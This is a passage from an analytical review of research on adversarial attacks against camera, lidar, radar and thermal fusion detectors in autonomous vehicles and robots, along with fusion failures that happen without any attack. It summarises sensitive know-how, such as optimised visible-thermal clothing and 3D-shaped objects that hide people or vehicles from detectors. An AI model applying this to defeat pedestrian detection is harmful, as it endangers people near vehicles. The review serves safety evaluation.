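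A shift of weight from one sensor to the other could explain this. Suppose training on camera attacks changes the weights in the earlier example from 2 and 3 to 1 and 4. An attacker then has to push the camera value below −2.5 instead of −0.75, so the network is more robust to camera attacks. But if the lidar value drops to 0, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network misses the person. With the original weights, it would have detected them. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

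Training on attacks against both channels at once avoided some of these problems. The early-fusion network became slightly more robust to attacks on the whole image and on the whole point cloud. The mid-fusion network was still less robust than the original to image attacks, and both networks were less robust than the originals to lidar attacks limited to cars. Training with attacks limited to cars almost always gave better results than training with unrestricted attacks, even when the later attack was unrestricted. Adversarial training therefore seems a poor way to make these fused networks safe, especially if it reduces accuracy on ordinary scenes.

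Repeating the YOLOv4 experiments on the KITTI recordings gave mostly the same results. But a different fused network, AVOD, was very vulnerable through both sensors, especially the lidar. AVOD converts the lidar points to an overhead map, which preserves small changes to their positions. The depth images used in the YOLOv4 versions smooth out some of these changes. The apparent robustness to lidar attacks may therefore depend partly on how the network prepares its input, as well as on having a second sensor.

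### Attacks through the camera alone

In 3D detection, the camera usually contributes less than the lidar. BEVFusion-PKU, a network that uses an overhead map, has a published mAP of 0.227 with the camera alone, 0.649 with the lidar alone and 0.679 with both, according to Cheng and colleagues. They found that scrambling lidar points harmed fused networks more than scrambling pixels did. One might expect an attack on the camera to have little effect on such a network.

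The tests used nuScenes recordings and covered six fused networks and one camera-only network, BEVFormer. The first attack digitally added a pattern to the road surface to hide everything nearby. The second added a pattern to one car to hide only that car. Both attacks left the lidar data unchanged. The table shows each result before and after the attack.

| Network | Road pattern: mAP, all classes | Road pattern: average precision, pedestrians | Pattern on a car: score of that car |
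|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.990 → 0.242 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.989 → 0.337 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.989 → 0.989 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.989 → 0.989 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.982 → 0.982 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.984 → 0.984 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
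| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.650 → 0.605 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The best-known figure from this work, the fall in mAP from 0.824 to 0.353, comes from one network in one scene, as the final version of the paper shows. It can look like an average over five fused networks because Cheng and colleagues mention it in a summary of tests on all five in the first version, from April 2023. The road pattern also seriously harmed BEVFusion-MIT but had almost no effect on the other four fused networks.

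Fusion did not protect the two vulnerable networks from this attack. They missed most of the pedestrians they had previously detected, while the camera-only network was almost unaffected. Cheng and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the image encoder. The two vulnerable networks use a transformer, which combines information from distant parts of the image, so a pattern on the road can affect the features of a person standing elsewhere. Most of the other networks use convolutional encoders, whose layers each combine only neighbouring pixels.

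The researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional encoder to check this explanation. The image areas where changes had the most effect were then mainly on objects rather than across the whole scene. This result supports the explanation, but it comes from a map of sensitive areas for one retrained network rather than a repeat of the attack.

The pattern on a car worked against all six fused networks. It lowered the car's average score from 0.728 to 0.156, below the detection threshold of 0.3, but hardly affected the detection of other objects. In a smaller digital test, patterns placed over two pedestrians in one image also lowered the pedestrians' scores considerably in both networks tested.

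#### How strong the evidence is for pedestrians

The pedestrian figures in the table come from a single scene, recorded while the car waited at a traffic light. Cheng and colleagues designed the road pattern using the first half of the recording and tested it on the second half, so the background was the same in both. They had full access to the network. In a driving simulator, with pedestrians who had not appeared in the design data, average precision for pedestrians still fell from 0.457 to 0.184.

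They also tested a printed pattern on a real road. Three people stood in positions similar to those of pedestrians in a nuScenes recording, and the researchers replaced the front camera image in 30 frames with photographs of them. Without the pattern, the people's average score was 0.672, almost the same as the original pedestrians' score. With the pattern, it dropped to 0.217, and each person's average was below the threshold.

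The lidar data in this test came from the original recording, so no lidar measured these three people. The close match between the original and the new scores suggests that this made little difference. But a test of three people in one place is weak evidence for how often the attack would succeed elsewhere, and no vehicle used the results to drive.

### Attacks through the lidar or radar alone

An attack on the lidar can succeed even when the camera image is clear. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) attacked MVX-Net, a fused network that attaches image features to lidar points, by simulating false lidar points near cars in KITTI recordings. To match what an attacker could inject with a laser, they placed the points only along the lidar's real beam directions, with at most one per beam.

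In a test on 100 randomly chosen cars, adding 20 false lidar points hid the car from MVX-Net in 39% of cases, and adding 200 hid it in 99%. The attack did not alter the image or place false points where they would cover the car. MVX-Net's design may help explain the result. Image features enter the network through the lidar points, so the camera can't provide a separate detection when those points mislead the network.

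Yang and colleagues had access to the network's parameters and tested only cars. They report no control with the same number of randomly placed points, so we can't tell how much of the effect depended on careful optimisation. A person might be easier to hide, but this experiment doesn't test that.

The closest recent study, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses radar instead of lidar. It disturbed one sensor at a time in five fused networks, two that detect objects and three that estimate depth. The camera disturbances were various kinds of blur and a lens distortion, none optimised against a particular network.

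The strongest camera blur cut the mAP of both object detectors, RADIANT and CRN, by about 25%. Deleting 70% of the radar points cut mAP by less than 3%, and large errors in the radar's distances cut it by 4% to 8%. The strengths of camera and radar disturbances aren't directly comparable, but the difference fits how these networks usually generate candidates from the camera image and then discard radar points that don't match one.

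This makes the networks hard to fool through the radar, but the radar also can't compensate much when the camera fails. The researchers disturbed only the front camera's images. As the disturbances became stronger, the scores levelled off at about 0.27 for RADIANT and 0.35 for CRN, possibly because the networks had lost most objects in front of the car while the other cameras still worked. If so, the radar recovered few of those objects.

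### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Wang and colleagues compared fused networks with single-sensor networks under the same attack, while the Cheng and Yang teams tested whether an attacker could defeat a fused network at all. A fused network can do better than a single-sensor network and still fail. With the pattern on a car, the six fused networks gave it an average score of 0.156, compared with 0.095 from the camera-only network. Both scores are below a threshold of 0.3, so the car goes undetected.

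The amount an attack changes each pixel matters too. Wang and colleagues limited this amount, even when the attack covered the whole image. Cheng and colleagues used patterns that covered a small part of the image but could change that part completely. Fusion seems to help most against small changes to each pixel, where correct evidence from the other sensor can still decide the result. Consistent with this, the colour-and-depth classifier that Zheng and colleagues tested was only slightly more robust to patches than an ordinary colour network.

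The choice of network matters at least as much. The road pattern ruined two of the six fused networks and left the other four intact, and AVOD was far more vulnerable to lidar attacks than the YOLOv4 versions. Measurements on one fused network are therefore weak evidence about another, even if both use the same sensors.

The attacks also had different goals, so the same drop in mAP can be more dangerous in one study than in the other. Wang and colleagues tried to shift and resize the boxes, while Cheng and colleagues tried to lower the detection scores. A badly placed box can count as a miss in mAP even though a robot would still stop for it, but if a detection's score falls below the threshold, the robot has no box to react to.

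The false lidar points worked best on distant cars, whereas a larger version of the road pattern was effective up to 9 m from the camera but had almost no effect at 10 m. The camera attack is therefore probably more serious for a slow robot, which mainly has to react to people within a few metres.

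## Attacks that reach every sensor at once

In the attacks on fused networks described so far, one sensor still supplied correct data. Two independent channels with the either-channel rule would survive most of these attacks, because the second detector would still report the person. That protection requires that an attacker does not or cannot attack all the sensors at once, a condition Cao and colleagues stated in 2021. Several groups, including theirs, have since built single objects that affect two or three kinds of sensor. Most of these objects hide vehicles or road obstacles, but a 2026 study tested clothing on people recorded by both a visible-light camera and a thermal camera.

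### One surface, several signals

A jacket has a colour, a heat signature and a shape, and each kind of sensor responds mainly to one of them, so a pattern made for one sensor is unlikely to fool another by accident. But an attacker can use a computer to search for a combination of properties for a single surface that fools every detector.

Under the either-channel rule, the person stays hidden only if

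visible score < threshold and thermal score < threshold

The search therefore tries to lower both scores, for example by minimising their sum. Suppose a person in plain clothes scores 0.90 in the visible image and 0.85 in the thermal one, and the threshold is 0.5. A printed shirt that lowers only the visible score, to 0.10, does not hide the wearer, because the thermal detector still reports the person. A garment that lowers the scores to 0.40 and 0.45 hides the wearer from both detectors, even though it reduces the visible score much less than the shirt does.

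Clothing meant to hide its wearer from both visible and thermal detectors has to fit two patterns on the same cloth. In the garment that Zhu and colleagues designed for their 2026 study, each spot either carries a printed colour or is covered with a material that looks cool to a thermal camera. Printed spots show the body's warmth, and the material has a fixed colour, so every cool spot leaves less room for the print. When they optimised both patterns with a straightforward method, the simulated garment hid its wearer from a visible detector in 48.2% of cases and from a thermal detector in 46.4%. A search method built to handle this conflict raised the simulated figures to 98.8% and 99.4%.

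### Five people in visible-thermal clothing

Earlier visible-thermal attacks mostly used flat patches, which worked only when the camera was within about 30° of straight ahead. Zhu and colleagues modelled a person, a shirt and trousers in three dimensions to optimise the clothing pattern for every viewing direction. They then placed the simulated person in 500 matched pairs of visible and thermal images.

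They attacked three fused networks (early, mid and late fusion) and a pair of separate YOLOv11 detectors, one for visible images and one for thermal. In simulation, all five success rates were between 98.8% and 100%. The simulation was probably too easy, since the detectors missed at most 0.4% of simulated people in plain clothes but 9.4% to 19.6% of real ones.

In the physical test, five volunteers appeared in groups of two to four, indoors and outdoors, between morning and nightfall. Some wore the adversarial clothes, some wore ordinary clothes or clothes with a random visible-thermal pattern, and some held a flat visible-thermal patch from 2023. A phone and a thermal camera filmed them at the same time, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 m. The researchers recorded 116 videos and took one image pair per second from them, which gave 5,220 pairs. The table shows the percentage of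 people each detector missed.

| Clothing or object | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion | Visible alone | Thermal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 15.2 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Random pattern | 15.6 | 21.5 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Flat patch from 2023 | 33.4 | 33.3 | 27.6 | 21.0 | 22.2 |
| Adversarial clothes | 73.5 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 64.4 |

The experiment is convincing because the random pattern hid people no better than ordinary clothes did, so the materials alone had almost no effect. The optimised arrangement raised the miss rate by 52 to 64 percentage points over ordinary clothes, depending on the detector. By contrast, in the tests of insulating coats described earlier, a random arrangement hid about a quarter of the wearers from a thermal detector.

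The 5,220 image pairs, the total across all four conditions, show only five people. Images from the same video resemble one another, so the pairs amount to far fewer than 5,220 independent tests. The effect is too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentages could easily change with other wearers, postures or places.

All three fused networks missed the wearers more often than either separate detector did. Fusion may not be the reason, because the fused networks come from a different family of detectors and also missed more people in ordinary clothes. YOLOv11 may simply be a better detector. Still, fusing a visible and a thermal image did not protect any of these networks from a pattern designed for both.

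### How often both detectors miss the same person

The physical results include each detector's miss rate but not how often both detectors missed the same person, so the table applies the bounds derived earlier.

| Clothing or object | Both miss, at least | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 0% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| Random pattern | 0% | 0.9% | 8.8% |
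| Flat patch from 2023 | 0% | 4.7% | 21.0% |
| Adversarial clothes | 25.6% | 39.4% | 61.2% |

The two miss rates for the adversarial clothes add up to 125.6%, so both detectors must miss the person in at least 25.6% of cases. That is 2.7 times the highest possible rate of joint misses for ordinary clothes. The adversarial clothes therefore weaken the either-channel rule, however the two detectors' misses are correlated. The flat patch's two miss rates add up to only 43.2%, so they don't prove that it ever hid anyone from both detectors at once.

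The rule would still detect the wearer in at least 38.8% of image pairs, and perhaps in as many as 74.4%, while the late-fusion network detected the wearer in 20.8%.

Where the joint rate falls within its range depends on what causes the misses. If the wearer is far away, turned sideways or half hidden, both patterns and both images change together, which raises the rate. But the print and the cool areas are on different parts of the clothes, so a fold or a raised arm might spoil one pattern and leave the other intact, which lowers the rate. If the correlation between misses were 0.3, about the value implied by the nuScenes figures for pedestrians missed by camera and lidar, the joint rate would be 46%. That's only a rough guess, since the sensors are different and nuScenes involved no attacks.

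The range matters a great deal when a tracker is used. The robot in the earlier example approaches a person at 1 m per second, processes 10 frames per second and needs 4 consecutive detections within the first 80 frames to confirm the person. If misses in different frames were independent, it would fail to do so in the following share of approaches.

| Detection method | Misses per frame | Approaches without confirmation |
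|---|---|---|
| Either-channel rule, unrelated misses | 39.4% | 0.3% |
| Either-channel rule, greatest possible overlap | 61.2% | 32% |
| Late fusion | 79.2% | 89% |

A difference of about 22 percentage points per frame thus separates failure in 0.3% of approaches from failure in almost a third. The 0.3% is probably too low, because real misses seem to come in runs. Zhu and colleagues scored images taken a second apart, so their percentages can't show how long the runs last.

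### What the attacker needs to know

#### The confidence threshold

The clothing study counted people as hidden at a threshold of 0.6, so a robot with a lower threshold would find some of them.

The best indication of how many hidden people a lower threshold would reveal comes from a different attack. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a printed board that hides vehicles from visible and thermal detectors in drone images. Against YOLOv5 on one dataset, the attack's success rate was 73.3% at a threshold of 0.6, 67.5% at 0.4 and 64.0% at 0.3. Halving the threshold therefore reduced the success rate by only about nine percentage points. If the clothing behaves similarly, a lower threshold would reveal a few of the hidden people, but most would stay hidden.

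#### Access to the network

The success rates in the clothing study are also white-box results. To test the attack without access to the target detector, Zhu and colleagues tried patterns made for one detector on others in simulation. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Pattern made for | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion | Separate YOLOv11 pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 100.0 | 99.0 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
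| Mid fusion | 81.8 | 100.0 | 39.0 | 0.4 |
| Late fusion | 92.8 | 94.6 | 99.8 | 0.8 |
| Separate YOLOv11 pair | 61.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 98.4 |
| All four together | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 96.2 |

Patterns made for a fused network almost never worked against the pair of separate networks, but the pattern made for the pair worked fairly well against all three fused networks. This may be because a fused network can fail when only one of its inputs is wrong, so a pattern optimised against it may not fool both channels.

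But patterns made for the fused networks succeeded in 48.6% to 91.8% of cases against a second pair of separate detectors, based on a transformer network called Deformable DETR. Keeping the channels apart therefore can't fully explain why the YOLOv11 pair resisted the patterns. Its resistance may have more to do with YOLOv11 itself.

The protection disappeared when the attackers optimised one pattern against all four systems together. That pattern succeeded in 96.2% to 100% of cases on those systems, and in 76.4% to 99.0% on four others not used to design it. So an attacker who has a varied set of similar networks doesn't need the robot's own. These results come from simulation, and every pattern did much worse on real people. Even so, keeping secret which detector a robot uses looks like weak protection.

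### Patches with a visible and a thermal pattern

The flat patch in the clothing study was the unified adversarial patch that Wei, Huang and colleagues published in 2023. It relies mainly on its outline, which looks the same in both cameras' images, rather than on a detailed print. According to Long and colleagues, the search for such an outline typically uses a single pair of images, so the result fits that scene and works poorly in others. This is consistent with the patch's modest miss rates of 21.0% to 33.4% when volunteers held it at many distances and angles.

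#### Colours that the sun turns into heat

Long and colleagues rely on sunlight instead of separate materials. Sunlight warms dark colours more than light ones, so it turns a colour pattern into a heat pattern. They photographed printed colours with colour and thermal cameras and trained a small network to predict how bright each colour would look in the thermal image. They could then optimise one print for both cameras.

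Their physical model for the temperature of a surface in the sun is

*T*⁴ = *T*ₐ⁴ + α × *G* / (ε × σ)

where *T*ₐ is the air temperature, *G* is the power of the sunlight per square metre and α is the share that the surface absorbs. They give α as about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. In strong sunlight of 800 W/m² and air at 20 °C, with an emissivity of 0.95, the formula gives 106 °C for black and 46 °C for white. Both figures are too high, because the formula leaves out cooling by the air, but a large difference is realistic. Under indoor lighting of about 5 W/m², the difference shrinks to 0.6 °C. In a warehouse, this kind of print would therefore remain mostly an attack on the visible camera.

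The same limit casts doubt on some of the digital results. Long and colleagues report success rates of 63.0% to 73.2% on LLVIP, a set of low-light pedestrian images. In those tests, software added the thermal pattern that the small network predicted. At night there is no sun to produce that pattern, so a real print would probably not have worked on the thermal camera.

Long and colleagues also printed the board, put it on vehicles and filmed them with drones. Most of the evidence from this test is example images in which the vehicle goes undetected from various angles and distances. They report a success rate of 71.5% in visible images and 75.6% in thermal images, compared with at most 10.9% for single-colour boards, but they don't say how many images they used for this comparison. Results for a board on a car's roof seen from above are also weak evidence about a person seen from the front.

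#### Materials that differ in emissivity

In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) make the thermal pattern from materials with different emissivities. They argue that such a pattern survives changes in the weather. If a surface emits ε × σ × *T*⁴, a change in temperature makes every part of the patch brighter or dimmer by the same factor, so the pattern stays the same.

That would be a real advantage over a pattern that depends on sunshine, but the argument leaves out reflected radiation, which partly fills in the dark areas. With reflection included, two materials at the same temperature differ by

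difference = (ε₁ − ε₂) × σ × (*T*⁴ − *T*ₛ⁴)

where *T*ₛ is the temperature of the surroundings, as before. For emissivities of 0.95 and 0.10, a patch at 30 °C in a room at 20 °C has a difference of 51 W/m², whereas the formula without reflection gives 407. If the patch is at room temperature, the true difference is zero and the pattern disappears.

Huang and colleagues say that emission dominates in typical driving conditions, where the object is warmer than its surroundings. Outdoors, a surface that reflects a cold, clear sky would keep a strong contrast. But a patch lying in a factory hall might have almost none, while one warmed by a person's body would have some. The tests don't resolve this because they used existing image datasets and simulated scenes rather than a physical patch.

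In those tests, the success rate was 64.1% to 86.1%, depending on the detector and dataset. It fell to between 53.5% and 59.0% in simulated scenes such as deserts, snowfields and cities at night. The target in these scenes was a vehicle, and the patch could cover up to 30% of it. Scores for hidden targets typically fell below 0.15 to 0.20, so lowering the threshold to 0.3 would not have recovered many of them.

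#### Joint misses on vehicles

Both studies give separate rates for visible and thermal images, so the same bounds apply. The bounds are approximate for Long and colleagues because their success rate counts only targets that the detector found without the patch, and these may not be exactly the same in visible and thermal images.

| Attack and detector | Visible | Thermal | Both miss, at least | If independent | At most |
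|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, YOLOv5 | 69.2% | 73.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 69.2% |
| Long and colleagues, YOLOv8 | 63.0% | 67.4% | 30.4% | 42.5% | 63.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, YOLOv5 | 64.2% | 76.8% | 41.0% | 49.3% | 64.2% |
| Huang and colleagues, YOLOv11 | 61.0% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 61.0% |

Long and colleagues report main results of 71.5% and 65.2% for these two detectors on the same dataset. Each figure is exactly the average of the visible and thermal rates and is higher than the largest possible joint rate. A reader who takes "dual-modal" success to mean that both channels missed the vehicle would overestimate the joint rate, possibly by more than 30 percentage points.

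The figures also depend heavily on who ran the test. Long and colleagues report a 63.0% success rate for their own patch against YOLOv8 on LLVIP. When another group tested the method on the same dataset, it succeeded against YOLOv8 in only 18.07% of cases. That group had optimised the patch on a different detector, COMO, but even against COMO the rate was 24.29%. The comparison in MEC-Patch can't resolve the disagreement, because its figures for the older patch are identical to those of Long and colleagues.

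#### Moving the thermal image of the target

The lower figures come from *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an attack called CamoShift. The attack uses a patch that looks like an ordinary texture, such as rust or dried mud, and has a matching thermal pattern. The attack also shifts the target slightly in the thermal image, so that the fused network receives the visible and thermal targets in different positions.

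CamoShift had the highest success rates in their comparison. On LLVIP it hid targets in 57.32% to 73.64% of cases, and mAP for the COMO detector fell from 92.80% to 25.62%. But software made the shift by cutting the target out of the thermal image, filling the gap and pasting the target back nearby, which no patch on a real object could do. Zhu and colleagues say the shift represents the mismatch that arises when something moves and the two cameras capture it at slightly different times, but an attacker who controls only an object's surface doesn't control that timing.

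Their step-by-step test on vehicles shows how much the shift contributes. Against COMO, a patch with a thermal pattern succeeded in 53.1% of cases. Making the patch look natural lowered this to 44.2%, adding the shift then raised it to 60.2%, and balancing the competing goals better raised it to 64.2%. The 44.2% is therefore the better estimate of how often a camouflaged patch might succeed without the shift, though it comes from a simulated thermal pattern.

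By the usual definition of success, CamoShift hid vehicles from YOLOv8 in 93.7% of cases. When Zhu and colleagues required the detector to miss the vehicle at both its true and its shifted position, the rate dropped to 78.4%. In the cases that met only the usual definition, the detector still reported a vehicle slightly out of place. A robot would probably react to such a detection, so the stricter figure is the relevant one.

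### Objects that fool a camera and a lidar

An attack on both a camera and a lidar has to change something that both sensors record. Cao and colleagues changed an object's shape, because a dent or bulge in the surface alters both the light and shadow in the camera image and the points where the laser pulses hit. They simulated both effects and adjusted the shape until the fused system no longer detected the object.

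The attack was designed to make a car run into the altered object itself, such as a traffic cone or a box filled with something heavy. In simulations with three types of object and 100 scenes from KITTI, it succeeded at least 91% of the time against four fusion systems from the driving software Apollo and Autoware. Objects designed for one system worked against another 75% of the time. In tests of 3D-printed objects with real sensors, including a car with a camera and a 64-beam lidar, the reported success rate was at least 85%. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs.

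This disproves the general belief that one object can't fool both a camera and a lidar. It is weaker evidence about people, because a cone's maker can give it any surface, while a person would have to wear or carry a solid shape whose outline would change with every step. The lidar still received points from the objects, but the software misinterpreted those points.

Cao and colleagues also expect that adding cameras or lidars in other positions, or a radar, would make such an object harder to design but would not fundamentally defeat the attack.

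### Adding a radar

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) later tested that prediction on a system with a camera, a lidar and a radar, which measures distance with radio waves. The attack used small flat objects near a parked or moving vehicle. Their colours disturb the camera's detector, and they disturb the lidar's detector by adding or blocking lidar points. A smooth surface deflects part of the radar signal away from the receiver, so the echo from the vehicle becomes too weak to be detected.

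The researchers chose the objects by minimising the sum of the three detection scores, the same approach an attacker would use against two channels. They had full knowledge of the detectors and could prepare for a particular stretch of road. In the main road test, two drones carried the objects while a car with all three sensors approached the target vehicle, starting 30 m away and ending 5 m away. In another test, the objects sat on the target vehicle, disguised as signs.

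This study measured the share of frames in which every sensor missed the target, which the visible-thermal studies mostly did not measure. The table gives the percentage of frames missed. The value for the signs is a range calculated from the three separate rates.

| Test | Lidar | Camera | Radar | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, no attack | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, objects on drones | 96 | 93 | 100 | 90 |
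| Road, objects disguised as signs | 94 | 99 | 100 | 93–94 |
| Simulation, 100 scenes | 98 | 97 | 99 | 94 |
| Simulation, earlier camera-lidar object | 49 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, an earlier object designed to hide a vehicle from a camera and a lidar had no effect on radar, so the system found the vehicle every time. That result supports the case for adding sensors, but the rows above it show that radar helps little once the attacker designs the object to fool it too.

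In the test with drones, the lidar detected the vehicle in 4% of frames, the camera in 7%, and at least one of the three sensors in 10%. The lidar and camera therefore hardly ever detected it in the same frame, which is nearly the best case for the either-channel rule, but the rule still missed the vehicle in 90% of frames. If the three sensors' misses had been independent, the joint miss rate would have been 0.96 × 0.93 × 1.00, or 89%. Independence gives almost no protection once an attacker has pushed every sensor's miss rate close to 100%, although it protects well when each sensor rarely misses.

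Zhu and colleagues used a strict test of success, counting the attack as failed in any frame where even one sensor detected the vehicle. Their 2026 poster keeps that definition and reports the 2024 results again without new tests, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

#### Which fused systems depended on one sensor

The attack also worked in simulation on six networks that combine features or use one sensor to guide another. These networks found every target before the attack and between 0% and 10% of targets after it. For some of them, an attacker might not need to reach every sensor. The researchers changed the properties that mainly affect each sensor, one sensor at a time, and compared the resulting drops in the final score. For BEVFusion, the lidar accounted for 81% of the total effect and the camera for 19%. For RRPN, which fuses a camera with a radar, the radar accounted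 for 99%.

A method that merges finished detections from all three sensors was balanced much more evenly, with 37% for the lidar, 35% for the camera and 28% for the radar. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an attack on only some of its sensors may fail. Separate detectors are therefore harder to attack together, although the attack in this study succeeded.

#### From a hidden vehicle to a hidden person

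Detection distance matters for a robot. In the road test with drones, no sensor found the vehicle at more than 15 m. At least one sensor found it in 5% of frames between 15 and 10 m, and in 24% between 10 and 5 m. When the researchers fed the results into Apollo's planning software, the car stopped 8 m before the vehicle in the scene without an attack and hit it in both attacked scenes. According to Zhu and colleagues, the few late detections were too scattered for a tracker to accept.

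A slow robot moving at 1 m per second would have more time. At 10 frames per second, it would capture 50 frames while going from 10 m to 5 m. If each frame had an independent 24% chance of a detection, a tracker that needs 4 detections in a row would confirm the target in only about 11% of approaches. A robot that stopped at the first detection from any sensor would almost certainly stop in time, but, as usual, it would also make more false stops.

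These experiments did not test hiding a person from a camera, a lidar and a radar together. A person reflects less radar energy than a car and returns fewer lidar points, which could make a person easier to hide. But people also turn, bend and walk, which could make them harder to hide, because the attack relied on placing objects in carefully chosen positions relative to a rigid target. In the road tests, the objects still worked when slightly out of position and at speeds of 5 to 20 mph, but those were the speeds of the approaching car, not of the target.

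## How fusion fails without an attacker

A fused network can miss a person even when no one has designed an object to fool it. This can happen when a worker stands behind a glass door, a thermal camera stops delivering a usable image, or one sensor's data arrive a tenth of a second late. In some of these cases the network does worse than a detector trained with only one sensor, because it has learned to depend on data that are now missing or wrong.

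### Networks that expect a warm body

People in visible-thermal training images almost always appear warm. Both cameras record them by day, but often only the thermal camera does at night. A network can therefore learn that a place without body heat contains no person. That rule works on the training images but fails when a person is behind a window, because glass blocks the infrared radiation from their body.

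Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, examined KAIST, CVC-14 and FLIR, three widely used sets of visible-thermal driving recordings. They found no images of people who show up on the visible camera but not on the thermal one. So they recorded ROTX-MP, a test set of 1,000 such image pairs, with eight volunteers at distances of up to 15 m, on streets and indoors. In 737 pairs, the volunteers are behind a window. In the other 263, some wear heat-insulating clothing, such as firefighting gear, while others in the same image wear ordinary clothes.

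Kim and colleagues then trained an existing visible-thermal detector on each of the three standard datasets, with and without a correction for this bias, and tested it on ROTX-MP. The last column of the table comes from *MSCoTDet* (2024), a follow-up in which the same group added language models to the fusion. All figures are average precision.

| Training data | Original detector | With the correction | MSCoTDet |
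|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 21.69 | 70.44 | – |
| CVC-14 | 13.36 | 34.96 | 57.65 |
| FLIR | 12.23 | 57.09 | 67.33 |

Three other fused networks trained on KAIST scored between 3.64 and 36.95. The oldest and simplest scored highest, although it did worst of the three on KAIST's own test images. The lowest scorer was a transformer. Good results on a standard dataset therefore don't show that a network can find people without a heat signature.

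#### How the correction works

The correction adds two small classifiers, one for the visible features and one for the thermal features. If they agree on whether a region contains a person, the network uses its combined score as usual. If they disagree, it subtracts the effect of the thermal image alone:

corrected score = combined score − *k* × thermal-only effect

where *k* is 0 when the classifiers agree and 1 when they disagree. Suppose a person behind glass gets a combined score of −1, where anything below 0 means "no person", and the missing heat alone contributes −3. The corrected score is −1 − (−3) = 2, so the network reports the person. The same subtraction applies to night images during training, which stops the network from learning to rely on heat alone.

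When Kim and colleagues applied the subtraction to every image instead of switching it on and off, average precision on ROTX-MP fell from 70.44 to 56.45, and performance on ordinary KAIST images also got worse. KAIST results normally use the log-average miss rate, which averages the percentage of missed people over thresholds that give between one false detection per 100 images and one per image. The miss rate was 12.10 with constant subtraction, 8.54 with the switch and 8.67 for the original detector.

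Detection on ordinary images improved slightly overall but got worse in some conditions. On KAIST, the miss rate at night rose from 5.05 to 5.93. On CVC-14, the miss rate fell from 11.08 to 7.71 at night but rose from 23.87 to 27.81 by day.

Kim and colleagues don't report how a detector with only a visible camera performs on ROTX-MP, so we can't tell exactly how much the thermal channel lowers the score. Reflections in the glass, indoor scenes and a different camera could also lower it. But the correction more than tripled the score without adding any training images of people hidden in thermal, so the learned dependence on heat is probably the main cause. One group produced both the correction and the follow-up, and tested them on one set with eight people. Tests that remove a channel entirely provide independent support.

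### When one channel goes missing

In *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested fused networks on KAIST with either the visible or the thermal image removed. One network, CPFM, had a miss rate of 6.62 with both images, 17.8 without the visible image and 46.7 without the thermal one.

A rise is unavoidable, since each image contains information that the other lacks. We need detectors trained on only one channel to judge how much of the rise comes from losing that information. *Strip-Fusion* (Kanu-Asiegbu, Jotwani and Du, 2026) reports KAIST results for two such YOLOv5 networks. The table gives log-average miss rates.

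| Network | Visible only, day | Visible only, night | Thermal only, day | Thermal only, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, trained on that channel alone | 18.95 | 30.81 | 24.83 | 15.69 |
| CPFM, trained on both | 30.72 | 80.9 | 20.52 | 11.24 |
| CMPD, trained on both | 41.55 | 77.66 | 40.96 | 24.35 |
| Tian and colleagues, trained for missing data | 24.66 | 44.7 | 22.27 | 5.87 |

Without its thermal image at night, CPFM missed 80.9% of people, while a visible-only detector missed 30.81%. The visible images evidently contained enough information to find most people, but CPFM had not learned to use it. Without the visible image, CPFM did better than the thermal-only detector. The networks have different architectures, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 50 points is hard to explain unless CPFM depends strongly on the thermal channel.

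Tian and colleagues simulated a missing channel by reducing the contrast of its image to zero, which leaves a uniform grey. With ordinary training, their own network had a miss rate of 13.46 on intact images, 14.31 when the thermal contrast was halved, and 70.72 when it was zero. An engineer who tested this network with a slightly degraded thermal camera would get almost no warning of how often it would miss people if the camera failed.

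#### Learned weights did not solve the problem

Many fused networks contain layers that estimate the quality of each channel and give the poorer one less weight. Tian and colleagues added such layers to a simpler network. The layers helped when both images were intact, but without the thermal image, adding them raised the miss rate from 53.54% to 61.08% by day and from 90.25% to 93.35% at night. The layers had not been trained on blank images, so there was no reason to expect them to estimate the quality of one correctly.

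Adding degraded images to the training data of the simpler network, which has no quality layers, cut its miss rate at night without thermal input from 90.25 to 56.6, but raised its miss rate by day with both images intact from 19.41 to 23.1. To avoid this trade-off, Tian and colleagues trained two copies of the network together. One copy received image pairs in which one channel was sometimes degraded, the other received the intact pairs, and the training penalised differences between their outputs. The second copy, whose weights were a slowly updated average of the first copy's, became the final detector. Its miss rate was 8.63 with both images and 31.35 without thermal, compared with 13.46 and 70.72 for the same network with ordinary training.

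This is a large improvement, but the result without thermal is still worse than the YOLOv5 network's when trained on visible images alone. AUNet is also trained for missing data, which lets it accept any combination of channels. Neither approach can recover information that the remaining image doesn't contain.

#### Removing a camera or a lidar

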